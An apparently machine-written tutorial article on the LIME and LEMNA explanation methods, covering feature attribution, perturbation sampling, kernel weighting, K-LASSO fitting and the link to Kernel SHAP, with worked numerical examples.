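# LIME and LEMNA: explaining neural networks with local surrogate models

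## Explaining a single output of a neural network from the outside

LIME and LEMNA explain a single output of a machine learning model, typically a neural network, without looking inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to explain the predictions of any classifier. Guo, Mu and colleagues introduced LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) in *LEMNA* (2018) to explain neural networks used in computer security. Both methods make altered copies of an input, record how the model's output changes, and fit a simple regression to the results. Its coefficients indicate which parts of the input mattered most.

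In an example from Guo and colleagues, a customer writes that a product is "not worth the price for the durability" but also mentions its "cool effects", and a classifier labels the review as negative. Explaining this output means identifying which words led the classifier to that label.

The answer is easy to find for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The word "cool", for example, has the same weight in every review. A deep neural network has no such fixed weight for each word. It may contain millions of neurons, and a word's effect on the output depends on the words around it.

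### Attributions, local and global

The answer is usually a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, write it as a vector of relevance values $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_d)$, one for each of the input's $d$ features. Features with positive values count towards the prediction, and those with negative values count against it. In the review, one would expect "not worth the price" to receive positive values for the label "negative", and "cool" to receive a negative one.

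A contribution only makes sense in comparison with some alternative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a situation without that cause. They therefore define attributions relative to a baseline input, such as a black image for an object recognition network. For the review, a natural comparison is the same text without the word in question.

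An attribution for this one review is a local explanation, meaning that it accounts for one output on one input. A global explanation accounts for the whole model. An example would be a short list of rules that reproduced the classifier's label on every review. The two can differ considerably, since the word "durability" may hardly affect the label across thousands of reviews and still decide it in this one. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation faithful to the whole model would also be faithful near each input, but that for complex models it remains difficult to find one that people can understand. LIME and LEMNA aim only for local explanations.

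### Methods that look inside the network

A black-box method only sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. With the review, it might delete "not", run the classifier again and record the new probability of the label "negative". A white-box method also uses the network's internal parameters, for example by tracing the output back through the layers to the words. Three white-box methods come up repeatedly in comparisons with LIME and LEMNA.

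In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) use gradients to rank an image's pixels. They take the derivative of the score for a class with respect to each pixel, and a pixel ranks highly if a tiny change in it would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiply the total for each feature by the distance that the feature travels:

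$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes **layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)**, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each supplied, and the total stays the same in every layer.

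A one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how plain gradients can mislead. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the plain gradient method assigns an attribution of zero to the only variable. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. This equals the full change in the output, because integrated gradients always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

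The same paper objects to LRP for a different reason. When two networks compute exactly the same function with different internal wiring, LRP may give different attributions for the same input. Black-box methods avoid this problem, apart from the randomness in their choice of altered copies, because they depend only on inputs and outputs.

Whether an analyst needs a black-box method depends on what they can access. Warnecke and colleagues mention remote audits of a learning service, where the auditor cannot access the network. Guo and colleagues add that security practitioners often work with pre-trained models whose architecture, parameters or training data are not all available. But a company that runs its own malware detector can access the network, and Warnecke and colleagues point out that a black-box method then leaves valuable information unused.

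### Surrogate models and fidelity

LIME and LEMNA both use a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network, either near one input or over many. For the review, the surrogate could be a linear formula that takes the presence or absence of each word and estimates the probability that the classifier would output "negative". A person can read the formula's coefficients as a feature attribution, though nobody would use the formula to classify reviews in general.

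LIME is closely related to the gradient method. Simonyan and colleagues justify using derivatives by treating them as the coefficients of a linear approximation to the network around the image, so they too replace the network locally with a linear model. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change, whereas LIME estimates its coefficients from visible changes, such as removing whole words, without access to the derivative.

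Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation or surrogate matches what the network does. It is separate from the network's accuracy. If a classifier labels reviews as negative because they contain the name of a certain shop, an explanation with high fidelity will identify the shop's name as the reason, even though it is a poor one. An explanation that identified "not worth the price" instead would seem more sensible but would misdescribe what the network does.

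Researchers measure fidelity in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that use at most ten features for any input and counted how many of those features an explanation recovered. Guo and colleagues compared the surrogate's predicted probabilities with the network's. They also deleted the features that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the network's label changed.

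Sundararajan and colleagues describe a weakness of deletion tests. Altering some of an image's pixels may make it look unnatural, and the network's score may drop simply because the image is off-distribution, meaning unlike any input the network receives in training or in use. The researchers found that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of altering the data from those of a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. The problem affects LIME and LEMNA's explanations as well as the deletion tests used to check them, because both methods use altered inputs to produce explanations.

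### What Ribeiro and colleagues wanted from LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote for people who must decide whether to rely on a classifier or on one of its predictions. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with her medical knowledge before acting on the prediction.

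At other times, people must decide whether to deploy the model at all. They usually check its accuracy on data held back from training, but this can be misleading. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that relies on the number will score well in validation but fail on new patients. This fault is very hard to spot from the predictions alone, but it is obvious from an explanation that lists the patient ID as a reason. For this second use, the paper adds SP-LIME, which selects a small, varied set of predictions for a person to inspect together with their explanations.

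These aims explain much of LIME's design. Its explanations are short because people cannot take in hundreds of weights at once. They refer to things a person can recognise, such as words or image patches, even when the classifier works on long vectors of numbers. LIME also treats every model as a black box, so users can compare quite different models in the same way.

However, this argument holds only if the user knows enough about the subject to recognise a bad reason and the explanation has high fidelity. If fidelity is low, a plausible list of words could give the user unwarranted trust in the model.

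### Recurrent networks and the case for LEMNA

The networks that Guo and colleagues had most in mind were recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, contrast these with standard feedforward networks, which process each example separately and keep nothing from it afterwards. An RNN processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In its basic form the hidden state $h_t$ at step $t$ is

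$$h_t = \phi(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the current element, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $W_x$, $W_h$ and $b$ are numbers that the network learns in training, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. When the network arrives at "worth" in the review, its hidden state already carries a trace of "not". It can give a single output after the last word, as in the classification of reviews, or an output at every step. A bidirectional RNN also processes the sequence from back to front, so that later elements can influence the treatment of earlier ones.

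This memory helps the network predict but makes its outputs harder to explain, because a word's contribution depends on its neighbours. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) applied LRP to a bidirectional network that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. In the resulting scores, negating words such as "not" counted against the class "very negative" before "horrible" or "waste" and in favour of it before "funny" or "good", so a single fixed score for "not" would misdescribe the network.

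The same problem arises in security software, where the network's input is harder for people to read. One task Guo and colleagues studied is finding where functions begin in a compiled program, which the network receives as a long sequence of bytes. The meaning of a byte depends heavily on the bytes beside it. Guo and colleagues argue that errors in the explanation also do more harm here than in image analysis, because one wrongly highlighted byte can mislead an analyst, while a few wrongly highlighted pixels at the edge of an object matter little.

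They held that LIME fails on such classifiers because of two assumptions:

- **Local linearity.** LIME assumes that close to the input, a linear model can stand in for the network. Guo and colleagues reply that in complex networks the linear region may be so small that many of the altered copies fall outside it, and the fitted line then describes the wrong thing.
- **Independent features.** LIME's surrogate adds up one contribution per feature. The weight of "not" is the same whether "worth" is still present in an altered copy or already gone, although an RNN treats the two cases differently.

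Ribeiro and colleagues had acknowledged that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggested estimating the explanation's fidelity on the altered copies and reporting it to the user. LEMNA addresses the two assumptions by fitting several linear models instead of one and keeping the coefficients of neighbouring features close together, so that the explanation can treat a phrase such as "not worth the price" as a unit.

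Guo and colleagues overstated the case for LEMNA when they wrote that no existing explanation method worked well on RNNs. Arras and colleagues had extended LRP to RNNs a year earlier, and Warnecke and colleagues count gradients, integrated gradients and LRP among the methods that apply to them. LEMNA is therefore most clearly needed when an analyst has no access to the network's internals.

### Networks that choose actions

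LIME and LEMNA also serve as baselines for explaining networks that choose actions instead of labels. These networks come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error in an environment. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as the location and speed of a self-driving car. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as accelerating or braking. After each action, the agent receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is a number that, for the car, might be positive for progress along the road and strongly negative for a collision.

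The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) defines it as a mapping from states to the probabilities of the available actions, with the notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes this mapping. Training aims at a high return, which is the total reward that the agent collects from a state onward. *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) gives the usual discounted form:

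$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives at the third step adds $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$ to the return. An agent should prefer the later reward to an immediate reward of 5, even if the first two steps bring nothing.

From the outside, such a policy looks much like the review classifier. One can change the recorded speed or position of the car, run the network again, measure how the probability of braking changes, and fit a surrogate to the results. The resulting attribution concerns the choice of one action in one state, but how good that action is depends on the return, and therefore on states the car has not yet reached.

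## How LIME divides an input into parts and perturbs it

LIME first divides an input into parts and makes altered copies of it. How it does this determines much of the explanation, because the linear model it then fits can give weights only to those parts and learns only from those copies.

### Interpretable components

Ribeiro and colleagues describe each input in two ways, because networks often work on numbers that mean nothing to a person. The first description, $x$, is the input as the network receives it. The second, $x'$, is a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each interpretable component, a part of the input that a person can recognise and LIME can switch off. The components are words in a text and super-pixels in an image, where a super-pixel is a contiguous patch of similar pixels.

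Every entry of $x'$ is 1 because $x'$ represents the original input, which contains all the parts. To make a perturbed sample, LIME randomly chooses how many parts to keep and then which ones, giving a new binary vector $z'$. It then converts $z'$ back into an input $z$, such as a shorter text, and runs the network on it. The output $f(z)$ is the probability of the class that the user wants explained.

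For example, a classifier might label the six-word review "Cool effects but not worth buying" as negative. The table shows the original and three perturbed samples, with made-up probabilities.

| Words kept | $z'$ | $z$ | $f(z)$, probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Cool effects but not worth buying | 0.85 |
| 5 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | Cool effects but worth buying | 0.20 |
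| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | not worth buying | 0.95 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | Cool worth | 0.30 |

The second half of the algorithm uses only the columns for $z'$ and $f(z)$ and a weight for each sample based on its closeness to the original. LIME could try all 64 combinations for six words, but it samples because an image with 72 patches has more than $10^{21}$ combinations.

The released software follows a slightly different rule for text. It picks how many words to remove at random, with every number from one to the total equally likely (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). For the six-word review, one sample in six is therefore an empty text on average.

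By default, the software also treats all occurrences of a word as one component. The phrase "not worth the price for the durability" has seven words but only six components, and LIME removes both occurrences of "the" together. This default is a poor fit for classifiers that use word order, such as recurrent networks. For these, the LIME package's documentation recommends a setting that makes each position a separate component and replaces each removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The placeholder keeps the remaining words in their positions, but it probably never appeared in the classifier's training data.

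Removing a word can also change the numbers that represent the other words. Mardaoui and Garreau study classifiers that receive a text as a TF-IDF vector, which scores each word by its frequency in the text and its rarity in the whole collection. The vector is scaled to length 1, so when LIME deletes a word, the scores of the remaining words go up.

### Images

LIME divides an image into patches before perturbing it. By default, the software uses an algorithm called quickshift, which Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* as a search for dense clusters of pixels. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, so nearby pixels of similar colour end up in the same patch.

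The software then flips a fair coin for every patch, instead of first drawing how many to keep. If $\xi_u$ is the original value of pixel $u$, $\bar\xi_u$ its replacement and $z'_j$ the coin flip for the patch $j$ that contains it, the new value is

$$z_u = z'_j\,\xi_u + (1 - z'_j)\,\bar\xi_u$$

This hardly matters with few patches, but with many it changes which copies LIME uses. In Garreau and Mardaoui's example image, which has 72 patches, coin flips keep 36 on average, and about 95 percent of copies keep between 28 and 44. Under the original paper's rule, every number would be equally likely, so roughly one copy in seven would keep more than 61 patches, which practically never happens with coin flips. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) contrasts this behaviour with the usual picture of LIME, in which many samples lie close to the original. The software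 can still give the closest copies more weight, but even those usually lack at least a third of the image.

### Tables of numbers

A policy often receives a row of numbers, such as a car's speed, its position and its distance from the car ahead. A number has no obvious "off" state, so the software uses a table of training data supplied by the user to choose replacement values. For a policy, the user would first have to record states from the environment, and the choice of states would affect every explanation.

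By default, LIME cuts the range of each column into quartiles, which are four bins with about a quarter of the training rows in each. An interpretable component is then a statement such as "speed is between 50 and 75". The source code, *lime tabular*, shows how the software builds a perturbed sample:

1. For each column, it draws a bin at random, in proportion to the number of training rows in that bin.
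2. It enters 1 in $z'$ if this is the bin of the original input, and 0 otherwise.
3. It draws an actual number from within the bin, so that it has a complete row to send to the network.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the third step as a draw from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the bin, whereas *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes it as a uniform draw.

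With four equally full bins, each component stays at 1 in only a quarter of the samples. If the state has eight numbers, a perturbed sample keeps two of the original bins on average, and about one sample in nine keeps four or more. *Explainability Fact Sheets* notes that the samples therefore resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, although LIME counteracts this by giving closer samples more weight.

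Binning also hides differences within a bin. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two inputs in the same bins receive the same explanation, apart from random variation. Suppose speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a policy brakes whenever the speed exceeds 60. The car does not brake at 52 but does at 74, although both speeds lie in the bin from 50 to 75. If LIME samples evenly within each bin, the policy brakes in 60 percent of the samples from this bin and in a third of the samples from the other three bins. LIME therefore gives speed a weight of about 0.27 in favour of braking in both states.

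The number of bins also affects the weights, and Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing it can reduce a weight to zero. Suppose instead that the probability of braking rises steadily with speed, from 0 at standstill to 1 at 100, and that the car is travelling at 52. With four bins, the average probability is 0.625 in the car's own bin and about 0.46 in the others, so speed gets a weight of about 0.17. With three bins, the car's speed falls in the middle one. The average probability is 0.5 both in that bin and across the two outer bins, so speed gets a weight of zero, even though it is the only input that affects this policy.

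A gradient would be the same in both cases, because it measures the slope at 52. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of tabular LIME, makes the general point that binning breaks the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the gradient of the function.

If users switch binning off, LIME draws each number from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the training column. The `sample_around_instance` setting centres the distribution on the input instead. According to the source code, this setting has an effect only when binning is off, and binning is on by default. A user who wants to know how a policy responds to small changes around one state therefore needs to change both settings.

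The package also includes an explainer for recurrent networks that take a row of numbers at each time step. It joins these rows into one long row, so ten steps of eight numbers become 80 components. LIME draws a value for each component without regard to the values at neighbouring steps, so a car's speed in a perturbed input could jump from 20 to 90 and back within three steps.

### Which parts, and what replaces them

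Garreau and Mardaoui worked out exactly how the choice of patches affects LIME's explanation of a very simple model, a shape detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. They ran LIME on a handwritten digit and replaced missing patches with black. When the shape extended over $p$ patches, each of them received a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 1 for a single patch, one half for two and one eighth for four.

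The detector outputs 1 only when all $p$ patches are present. Even when one patch is kept, the other $p-1$ coins must all come up "keep", which has probability $1/2^{p-1}$. The detector and the image are the same for every $p$. An object that the segmentation cuts into many pieces can therefore look unimportant beside one that it leaves whole.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's automatically generated patches are unacceptable when the image is noisy or when one object partly covers another, and that this makes LIME unsafe for many medical images. It lets users draw the patches themselves, so a doctor could make a skin lesion one patch. This helps if the user knows where the meaningful boundaries are, but it also builds the user's expectations into the explanation. For example, if the network relies on half of the lesion and some of the surrounding skin, no patch matches what it uses.

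Patches cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole image, so no particular patches account for the label, but LIME will still rank them. A component that switched the whole image between sepia and ordinary colours would reveal the reason, but the user would have to suspect the tone beforehand.

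LIME perturbs an image by replacing some of its patches with a plain colour, which serves the same purpose as the baseline in integrated gradients. The 2016 paper uses grey. By default, the software fills each removed patch with that patch's average colour, but users can choose a fixed colour such as black.

Replacing a patch with its average colour works badly when the patch is already nearly uniform. A patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same after LIME has "removed" it, so the network's output barely changes and the sky receives a weight near zero, even if the network depends on it. Garreau and Mardaoui derive this possibility from their formula for the coefficients. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) raises the same concern and adds that using a fixed colour assumes that the colour itself doesn't influence the network's output, although black may well count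 as evidence for a class such as "night sky".

*LIMEtree* (2020) tests how much the fill colour matters by keeping the binary samples the same and changing only the fill from the average colour to black. The LIME explanation changes, and random variation between runs cannot be the cause because the samples were identical. The paper compares the choice of colour to the choice of bin boundaries for tabular data, which biases an explanation in a similar way.

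### Inputs the network has never met

Few people would write the review "Cool worth", and few photographs have half their area covered with flat patches of colour, so these inputs are off-distribution. LIME still uses the network's answers to them as evidence about its answer to the original. As with deletion tests, those answers may reflect the strangeness of the copy more than the importance of the missing part.

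*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) checks whether the perturbed copies are unusual. For texts from online newsgroups, it compares LIME's copies with the training texts nearest to the original, using a statistical test of whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. The test often finds differences, both in the texts and in the classifier's outputs. For the outputs, it rejects a common distribution in more than a third of cases even when the samples are small. These results show that LIME runs the classifier on unfamiliar texts, but the classifier could still respond reasonably to a text with a few words missing.

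*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) provides stronger evidence because it examines the network's predictions. Blacking out parts of an image pushes the predictions towards unrelated classes and interferes with the network's use of the parts that remain visible. When parts were removed this way, LIME's explanations were inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

The paper substantially reduced the bias by using vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch as a separate token. An analyst can then remove part of an image by leaving out its tokens instead of covering it with black squares. This only works if the network accepts an incomplete set of tokens and the analyst can control what enters the network after the image has been divided, so it can't be used with a remote service that accepts only complete images.

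Another option is to fill the removed parts with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduces LIME-G, which replaces the grey fill with content from a generative model and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. The model receives the visible part of the image and fills in what might have been there. For example, if LIME-G removes a bird from a photograph of a tree, the model might fill the space with leaves.

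Plausible replacements make the copies more natural, but LIME-G then measures how the output changes when a part is replaced by something that fits the surroundings, whereas LIME with a grey fill measures how it changes when the part is hidden. If the generator is given an image of a dog with one ear missing, it may paint another ear. The classifier's output then stays the same, and the ear receives little weight even if the classifier relies heavily on ears. The explanation depends on the generator as well as the classifier, so an analyst who gets an odd result has two models to investigate.

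For tables, the weakness is that LIME draws each column separately. A perturbed row can therefore combine values that are each ordinary but never occur together, such as a high speed and a firmly applied parking brake. For a policy, some of these rows describe states that the environment could never produce. Sampling each value conditionally on the others would avoid many of them, but this requires a model of how the columns depend on one another, and the default software estimates only each column's own statistics.

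### The cost in queries

Each perturbed sample requires one query to the model, so the time to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, with 5,000 samples and no parallel processing. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network, an image classifier, took about 10 minutes.

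These timings are a decade old and a poor guide to speed on present hardware, but the number of queries is still a useful measure of the computation needed. By default, the software uses 5,000 samples for a text or a row of numbers and 1,000 for an image. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their tests on product reviews. Explaining several classes for the same input takes no more queries than explaining one, because each query returns the probabilities of all the classes.

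A plain gradient, by comparison, needs only one backward pass through the network. The difference matters most when explaining many outputs. Explaining 1,000 decisions from one run of an agent would take five million queries at LIME's default setting for tables, and a generative fill-in would also require running the generator for every copy.

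## How LIME weights the perturbed samples and fits a linear model

Once it has queried the network, LIME holds a list of binary vectors $z'$ and the outputs $f(z)$ that belong to them. It then looks for a simple model that reproduces these outputs near the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input $x$ as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

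$G$ is the set of candidate surrogate models, and $g$ is one of them. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates the network $f$ near $x$, and $\pi_x$ determines what counts as near. $\Omega(g)$ measures the complexity of $g$, for example by the depth of a decision tree or the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear model. The best explanation therefore balances fidelity to $f$ against simplicity.

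The definition would allow decision trees or lists of rules, but Ribeiro and colleagues used only linear models:

$$g(z') = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z'_j$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the amount that component $j$ adds to the prediction when it is present. The intercept $\beta_0$, which the 2016 paper leaves out of its notation, is the prediction when every component is missing. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed samples:

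$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

### The proximity kernel

The weights come from the proximity kernel

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A sample identical to the original has weight 1, a sample at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and one at twice that distance has weight 0.02. With a large $\sigma$, all samples count about equally.

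Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the cosine distance for text and the Euclidean distance for images. The released software uses the cosine distance for both and computes it between the binary vectors. If a copy keeps $k$ of $d$ components, its cosine distance from the original is $1 - \sqrt{k/d}$. The weight therefore depends on how many components LIME removed but not on which ones, so a copy of a review without "the" gets the same weight as a copy without "not".

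Garreau and Mardaoui write the software's kernel with $2\nu^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$ and give the default width as $\nu = 0.25$. At this width, a copy that keeps half its components has a weight of 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth has a weight of 0.02. But in their image with 72 patches, the coin flips leave nearly all the copies at a similar distance from the original. About 95 percent have weights between 0.32 and 0.68, so the kernel does little to make the explanation local.

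### K-LASSO and the complete algorithm

To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ components. They set $\Omega(g)$ to zero if $g has no more than $K$ nonzero coefficients and to infinity otherwise. To solve this exactly, they would have to compare every possible set of $K$ components, and there are more than 500 billion ways to choose ten patches from 72. They instead use an approximation called K-LASSO, which first selects the components and then estimates their coefficients.

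The selection uses the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$ to the squared error. If $\lambda$ is large enough, every coefficient is zero. As $\lambda$ falls, components enter the model one after another, and LIME keeps the first $K$. The penalty also pulls the coefficients of these components towards zero, so LIME re-estimates them by weighted least squares without the penalty.

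The complete algorithm is as follows:

1. Divide the input into components and represent it by a vector $x'$ of ones.
2. Draw a random binary vector $z'$ that keeps some of the components.
3. Convert $z'$ into an input $z$, such as a shortened text, and query the network for $f(z)$.
4. Compute the weight $\pi_x(z)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $N$ samples.
6. Run the lasso on the weighted samples, with $z'$ as the input and $f(z)$ as the target, and select $K$ components.
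7. Fit the selected components by weighted least squares.
8. Return their coefficients as the explanation.

Step 7 has an exact solution. If $Z$ is the matrix whose rows are the binary vectors, with a leading 1 for the intercept, $W$ the diagonal matrix of weights and $y$ the list of outputs, then

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W y$$

By default, the software fits the surrogate with ridge regression, which penalizes the squared coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau note that the penalty usually has little effect, because its strength is fixed at 1 while the squared error is summed over thousands of samples. But when the kernel is very narrow, the sample weights add up to very little, and the penalty can pull every coefficient towards zero.

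### Two words that matter only together

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "negative" if a text contains both "not" and "worth", and 0 otherwise. Let $z_1$ be 1 when "not" is present and 0 when it is absent, and define $z_2$ the same way for "worth". The classifier is then $f(z_1, z_2) = z_1 z_2$. There are only four possible samples, so LIME can use each of them once instead of sampling at random.

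For this example, let $D$ be the Euclidean distance between binary vectors, so that $D^2$ is the number of missing words. With $w = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$, the original has weight 1, each text with one word has weight $w$, and the empty text has weight $w^2$. The last two columns show the fitted surrogate's predictions for a very wide kernel and a narrow one.

| Words kept | $(z_1, z_2)$ | $f$ | Weight | Surrogate, $w = 1$ | Surrogate, $w = 0.1$ |
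|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, worth | (1, 1) | 1 | $1$ | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| not | (1, 0) | 0 | $w$ | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| worth | (0, 1) | 0 | $w$ | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | $w^2$ | −0.25 | −0.83 |

The two words play the same role, so they have the same coefficient $\beta$. LIME minimises

$$(1 - \beta_0 - 2\beta)^2 + 2w(\beta_0 + \beta)^2 + w^2\beta_0^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ to zero gives two equations:

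$$(1+w)^2\beta_0 + 2(1+w)\beta = 1$$

$$(1+w)\beta_0 + (2+w)\beta = 1$$

Dividing the first equation by $1+w$ and subtracting it from the second leaves $w\beta = w/(1+w)$. The solution is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+w}, \qquad \beta_0 = -\frac{1}{(1+w)^2}$$

Each word therefore has a coefficient of 0.5 at $w = 1$, 0.67 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.91 at $w = 0.1$. Only the kernel width changes between the three cases, not the classifier or the review.

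This happens because "not" has no single effect on this classifier. Adding it raises the output by 1 if "worth" is present and has no effect otherwise. The coefficient is an average of these two effects. Among the samples that contain "not", those that also contain "worth" have $1/(1+w)$ of the total weight, which is exactly the coefficient. A narrow kernel puts most of the weight on texts that still contain the other word, so each word looks almost decisive.

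The linear model cannot represent the classifier's need for both words, whatever the width. For any $w$, LIME would give the same two coefficients to a different model that adds $1/(1+w)$ to its score for each word present. Deleting "not" would halve that model's score but reduce the real classifier's score to zero.

The opposite kind of classifier, which outputs 1 if either word is present, makes the ambiguity clearer. Its coefficients are $w/(1+w)$.

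| $w$ | $\sigma$ | Coefficient if both words are necessary | Coefficient if either word is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With a very wide kernel, LIME assigns the two classifiers identical coefficients, although they give opposite answers whenever exactly one word is missing. With a narrow kernel, the coefficients differ, but the second classifier's words seem almost irrelevant, because deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer and the sample in which both are missing gets little weight.

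Checking the surrogate's fidelity on the perturbed samples, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend, would not reveal the problem in the first classifier. The surrogate accounts for $2/(2+w)$ of the weighted variation in the classifier's output, which is 67 percent at $w = 1$ and 95 percent at $w = 0.1$. The fit improves as the kernel narrows because the surrogate has to match little more than the original text and the two texts with one word missing. But at $w = 0.1$ the surrogate predicts −0.83 for the empty text, which is impossible for a probability.

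A surrogate with an extra term for the product $z_1 z_2$ would fit this classifier perfectly. But an image with 72 patches has 2,556 such pairs, and an explanation that listed them all would be long. LEMNA instead fits several linear models.

### Kernel SHAP as the same regression

The width is a matter of choice, which raises the question of whether some other weighting has a better justification. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived one from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the components are the players and the network's output is the payoff. Components join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in output when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

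$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,M\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$M$ is the number of components, $S$ is a set of components that have already joined, and $f(S)$ is the output when only those are present.

In the two-word example, "not" and "worth" can be added in two orders. In either order, the first word contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each word's average contribution, its Shapley value, is 0.5.

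Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the baseline output add up to the network's output for the original input. Missingness means that a component absent from the original receives zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a component's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other components are present, its attribution does not fall.

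They then found the weighting that makes LIME's regression produce these values. This method is Kernel SHAP. It sets $\Omega$ to zero and gives a sample that keeps $|z'|$ of $M$ components the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The denominator is zero for the original and the empty input, so their weights are infinite and the surrogate must match the network exactly at both. For the two words, this means $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$. The two remaining samples each have weight $1/2$, so the regression minimises $\tfrac12\phi_1^2 + \tfrac12\phi_2^2$ under that constraint. The minimum is at $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0.5$, which matches the average over orders.

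The next table compares the weights for a six-word text. LIME's column uses the cosine distance and the software's default width. Only the proportions within a column matter.

| Words kept | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.167 |
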